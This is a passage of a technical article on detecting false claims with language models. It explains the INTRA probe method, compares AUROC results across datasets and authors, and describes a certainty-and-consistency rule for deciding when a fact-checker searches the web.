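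The three remaining signals are the probability the model assigns to each token as it reads the sentence, the output of a probe on the hidden states from that reading, and the model's answer when asked whether the claim is true. To get that answer, the researchers showed the model ten examples and asked for a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE".

To get hidden states, the researchers placed each claim in the model's own turn, as a reply to the request "Generate true statement". Every claim was therefore formatted as the model's own answer, whoever wrote it, so the role label can't be the reason if a detector does better on some authors' claims than on others.

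### How INTRA scores a claim

The researchers' own detector, INTRA (intrinsic truthfulness assessment), combines several probes. It works in three steps.

First, it combines the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer into a weighted average:

h = Σ α_i h_i, where α_i = exp(θ · h_i) / Σ exp(θ · h_k)

Here h_i is the hidden state of token i, and θ is a vector, learned in training, that determines how much each token counts. Suppose θ · h is 0 for "lighthouse", 1 for "18" and 2 for "87". The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the last token of the year, "87", counts most. CH-Wang and colleagues had used the same kind of average in their probes.

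Second, a linear classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is true, p = σ(W · h). INTRA does this separately at each layer in the middle third of the network (layers 11 to 22 in Llama).

Third, it combines the layers' probabilities:

score = Σ β_l q(p_l) + b

The function q puts the layers on a common scale, because a probability of 0.6 may be unusually high at one layer and unusually low at another. A regression fits the weights β_l and the constant b on training claims that the first two steps did not use.

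Combining layers helped. With Llama, layers 11 to 22 together averaged an AUROC of 0.777 over the nine sets, compared with 0.744 for layer 16 alone. The first layers (0 to 8) reached only 0.653 and the last (24 to 32) only 0.680.

All the training claims came from AC-PopQA, a set of short answers generated by Llama 3.1 8B to questions about people and things of varying fame. The test claims in that set involve different subjects and question templates, but the same model generated them and they have the same general form.

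### Average results

Every row except the last shows the average AUROC over the three small models. The last column is calculated from the scores for each set and leaves out AC-PopQA.

| Method | All nine sets | Without AC-PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (how probable the model finds the whole sentence) | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| Stated judgement | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| INTRA | 0.733 | 0.717 |
| Stated judgement with five web search snippets | 0.775 | 0.777 |
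| GPT-4.1, without search | 0.840 | 0.839 |

INTRA has the best average of any method that uses a small model without search. Its lead over stated judgement, which means asking the model about the claim, comes from the dataset that supplied INTRA's training data. Stated judgement does slightly better on the other eight datasets, but INTRA is faster. With Ministral, INTRA took 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for stated judgement.

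INTRA's result also depends on the model. With Llama, it scored 0.777, matching stated judgement with search. It scored only 0.695 with Phi-4-mini, where two simpler probes scored 0.731 and 0.733.

### Knowledge or method?

GPT-4.1 judged the claims from memory and did better than the small models did with search. Without search, the best small-model methods, from sequence probability to INTRA, differ by only 0.045, while GPT-4.1 is 0.120 ahead of the small models' stated judgement. This suggests that a checker's knowledge may matter more than the method used to extract it. But knowledge may not explain the whole gap, because GPT-4.1 may also reason better and follow the instructions more reliably.

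Other comparisons of model size give mixed results. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models on AVeriTeC. Given only the claim, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right verdict 31.0 percent of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model 64.0 percent. With retrieved passages, the figures rose to 52.6 and 70.8 percent. The larger model was therefore more accurate without the passages than the smaller one was with them.

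However, most AVeriTeC claims are false, so a model can score well just by answering "refuted" most of the time. On a set of climate claims, the larger model answered "refuted" more than 85 percent of the time, and its accuracy was 24.0 percent, compared with 39.0 percent for the smaller model. The wording of a claim can also reveal the verdict. Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of AVeriTeC claims, with no language model and no evidence, and it was right 55.2 percent of the time.

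In *ClaimCheck*, model size made almost no difference when the models had no evidence. GPT-4o was right on 53.2 percent of AVeriTeC claims and Qwen3 4B on 52.0 percent. A system of small models with web search reached 76.4 percent.

Stored knowledge helps least with recent events. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) collected claims in five languages from Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write for misleading posts. It tested ten models on the most recent claims, all from 2025. Grok 4.3 with reasoning had the best score without search, a macro-F1 of 71.6 out of 100. With search, Grok 4.3 scored 83.8, and the weakest model, GPT-5-nano, scored 75.6. On these claims, unlike the ones GPT-4.1 judged, a weak model with search did better than a strong one without it.

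### Rare subjects and other languages

Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the AC-PopQA claims into five groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. INTRA did best in every group, as expected, since it was trained for this dataset. Stated judgement was strongest on the least-viewed subjects (100 views or fewer) and weakened as popularity rose.

Sequence probability showed the opposite pattern. It worked better on more popular subjects and failed on the rarest, probably because it covers the whole sentence, including the subject's name, and an obscure name makes a sentence improbable whether or not the rest is true. When a model answers a question, the name is already in the prompt, so the model's own answer doesn't have this problem.

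The researchers also compared five methods on five languages in X-Fact, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers have labelled. Four of the methods came first in at least one language.

| Language | Best method | Its AUROC | Average of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | Claim-conditioned probability | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Romanian | Claim-conditioned probability | 0.71 | 0.63 |
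| Tamil | Average token probability | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Georgian | INTRA | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Portuguese | Sequence probability | 0.59 | 0.55 |

These leads are probably too large, because the best of five noisy scores will exceed the average even if the methods are equally good. INTRA also might not win again on new Georgian claims. Stated judgement had a more basic problem, since the models refused to judge, or did something similar, on up to 58 percent of non-English inputs.

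### Claims by people and claims by models

The next table separates the claims by author. For the small models, it gives the average of the three checkers' individual AUROCs.

| Claims | Author | INTRA | Stated judgement | Sequence probability | Stated judgement with search | GPT-4.1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | People | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.655 | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| X-Fact | People | 0.580 | 0.533 | 0.490 | 0.731 | 0.628 |
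| UHead | Mistral 7B | 0.628 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Common Claims | GPT-3 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.642 | 0.731 | 0.803 |
| AC-WH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.709 | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.818 |
| AC-PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.847 |

Leaving out AC-PopQA, the methods without search average 0.09 to 0.13 lower on the two human-written sets than on the three machine-written ones. With search, the average is 0.02 higher on the human-written sets. This fits the common expectation that human-written claims are harder to check without search, but the sets also differ in ways other than authorship.

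The claims also differ in topic. UHead covers popular Wikipedia subjects, which a model has often read about, while AVeriTeC and X-Fact contain claims that journalists thought worth checking, many of them political. Some of these claims also depend on who made them and when, but the checker's input included neither the speaker nor the date.

Much of the gap comes from X-Fact, which covers 25 languages. On AVeriTeC, sequence probability did about as well as on the machine-written sets. AVeriTeC supplied only 349 claims, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

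The labels also differ. Professional fact-checkers judged the X-Fact claims, while Llama 3.1 70B judged the AC-WH claims by comparing them with documents. The good results with search on human-written claims may partly come from finding published fact-checks.

Three further sets contain sentences generated from templates, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland." INTRA averaged between 0.71 and 0.97 on these sets. No language model produced the errors in them, so the high scores fit the selection effect. But the researchers suspect that the sets have become too familiar, since many earlier methods were developed on them. With Llama, one simple probe reached 0.999 on the cities set but only 0.563 on AC-WH.

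### Llama on its own claims

Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers behind AC-PopQA and AC-WH and is also one of the three checkers. If writing a claim makes it easier to check, Llama should lead the other two checkers by more on these two sets than on the others. Vazhentsev and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it can be calculated from their published scores. For each set, the table shows Llama's AUROC minus the average AUROC of Ministral and Phi-4-mini.

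| Method | Llama's lead on its own two sets | Llama's lead on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| INTRA | +0.040 | +0.073 |
| Stated judgement | +0.093 | +0.026 |
| Sequence probability | +0.025 | +0.044 |
| Stated judgement with search | −0.006 | +0.006 |

With INTRA and sequence probability, Llama's lead is smaller on its own claims than on other authors' claims. With stated judgement, its lead is much larger on its own claims, but it also leads by 0.093 on UHead, which Mistral 7B wrote. Three of the other seven sets are the template sentences, on which all three models' stated judgements score almost the same, which lowers Llama's average lead on other authors' claims.

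Several other factors could push the comparison either way:

- The detectors trained on Llama's claims, whichever model they ran on. INTRA on Ministral had therefore also learned what Llama's mistakes are like, which could reduce Llama's lead on those sets.
- The selection effect should make Llama's false claims harder for Llama to reject than for the other two models.
- Llama 3.1 70B labelled the claims in AC-WH. If it shares some of the smaller model's false beliefs, it may have marked false claims as true, and Llama 3.1 8B would then get credit for accepting them.
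- Both sets include many obscure subjects, and Llama may simply know more about these than the other two models do.
- The wording isn't entirely Llama 3.1 8B's own. The 70-billion-parameter model turned each AC-PopQA answer into a full sentence.

With two sets and this many confounds, the calculation can't rule out an advantage of a few hundredths in either direction. It gives no sign of a large advantage that holds for every checking method. A better test would have Ministral and Phi-4-mini answer the same questions, train a detector on each model's answers, and have every model check all three sets.

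### Searching only when unsure

Bad search results can make a fact-checker less accurate than no search at all. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 AVeriTeC claims with and without evidence. It judged 81.0 percent correctly from memory and 87.3 percent with the annotators' evidence, but only 38.1 percent with passages from a simple keyword search. A checker could avoid some of these errors if it could detect when its memory was good enough.

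*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* proposes a rule for this, based on two signals that a model can give about anyone's claim. The first is certainty. The model judges the claim, and the software adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "true" and of all those that mean "false":

certainty = |p(true) − p(false)|

If the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.20, certainty is the difference, 0.55. But if both tokens give the same verdict, such as "True" and "true", the rule sets certainty to 1, which can overstate it. For example, if "True" gets 0.40, "true" gets 0.31 and "False" gets 0.29, the combined probability of the first two is only 0.42 higher than that of "False", yet certainty is still 1.

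The second signal is consistency. The model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. A separate model then estimates how strongly each explanation from one group contradicts each one from the other:

consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

The idea is that a model that knows the facts will stick to them under either assumption. If it is asked to assume that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it still explains that the capital is Canberra, so its explanations agree. A model that doesn't know the facts tends to go along with the assumption.

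Each signal counts as high or low depending on a fixed threshold, which gives four cases.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers from memory |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing and searches for that |
| Low | Low | Lets an agent search repeatedly and review what it finds |

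The researchers compared the rule with FIRE, an earlier system that uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. They used scientific claims written by experts (SciFact), world-knowledge claims written by language models (FeLMWk) and claims that combine four facts from Wikipedia (HoVER). The table shows GPT-4o's F1 separately for true and false claims.

| Claims | True claims, FIRE | True claims, new rule | False claims, FIRE | False claims, new rule |
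|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FeLMWk | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| HoVER | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The rule helped on every set and was no more useful for claims by language models than for the others. The small gains on SciFact could be due to chance, since the test used only 187 of its claims. Some of the improvement in the last case may come from the more thorough search, but the rule also did better than FIRE when both used FIRE's search module.

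A better way of deciding when and how to search made the largest difference for a weak model. On FeLMWk, it raised GPT-3.5's F1 for false claims from 0.23 to 0.66, nearly matching GPT-4.1, whose F1 rose only from 0.65 to 0.68.

The combined signal was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but consistency alone was better calibrated than the combined signal in nine of them. Consistency also requires only text, so customers of closed models can use it.

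Deciding when to search also takes computation. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), a rule based on stated confidence reduced the number of searches but not the total amount of text the model processed, because asking for the confidence took an extra call. Its advantage over searching every time varied with the model and the dataset. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) cites a comparison of 35 methods in which simple measures of uncertainty often matched complex systems in answer quality. Pavlíček and colleagues studied methods that decide whether to search again. When the evidence was easy to find, these methods used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

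The rule is most exposed to learned errors when it skips the search. If a model has firmly learned the wrong opening year for the Varnholm lighthouse, it is certain and consistent about that year, so the checker accepts it, or rejects the right one, without looking it up. This happens whether a person or a model wrote the claim.
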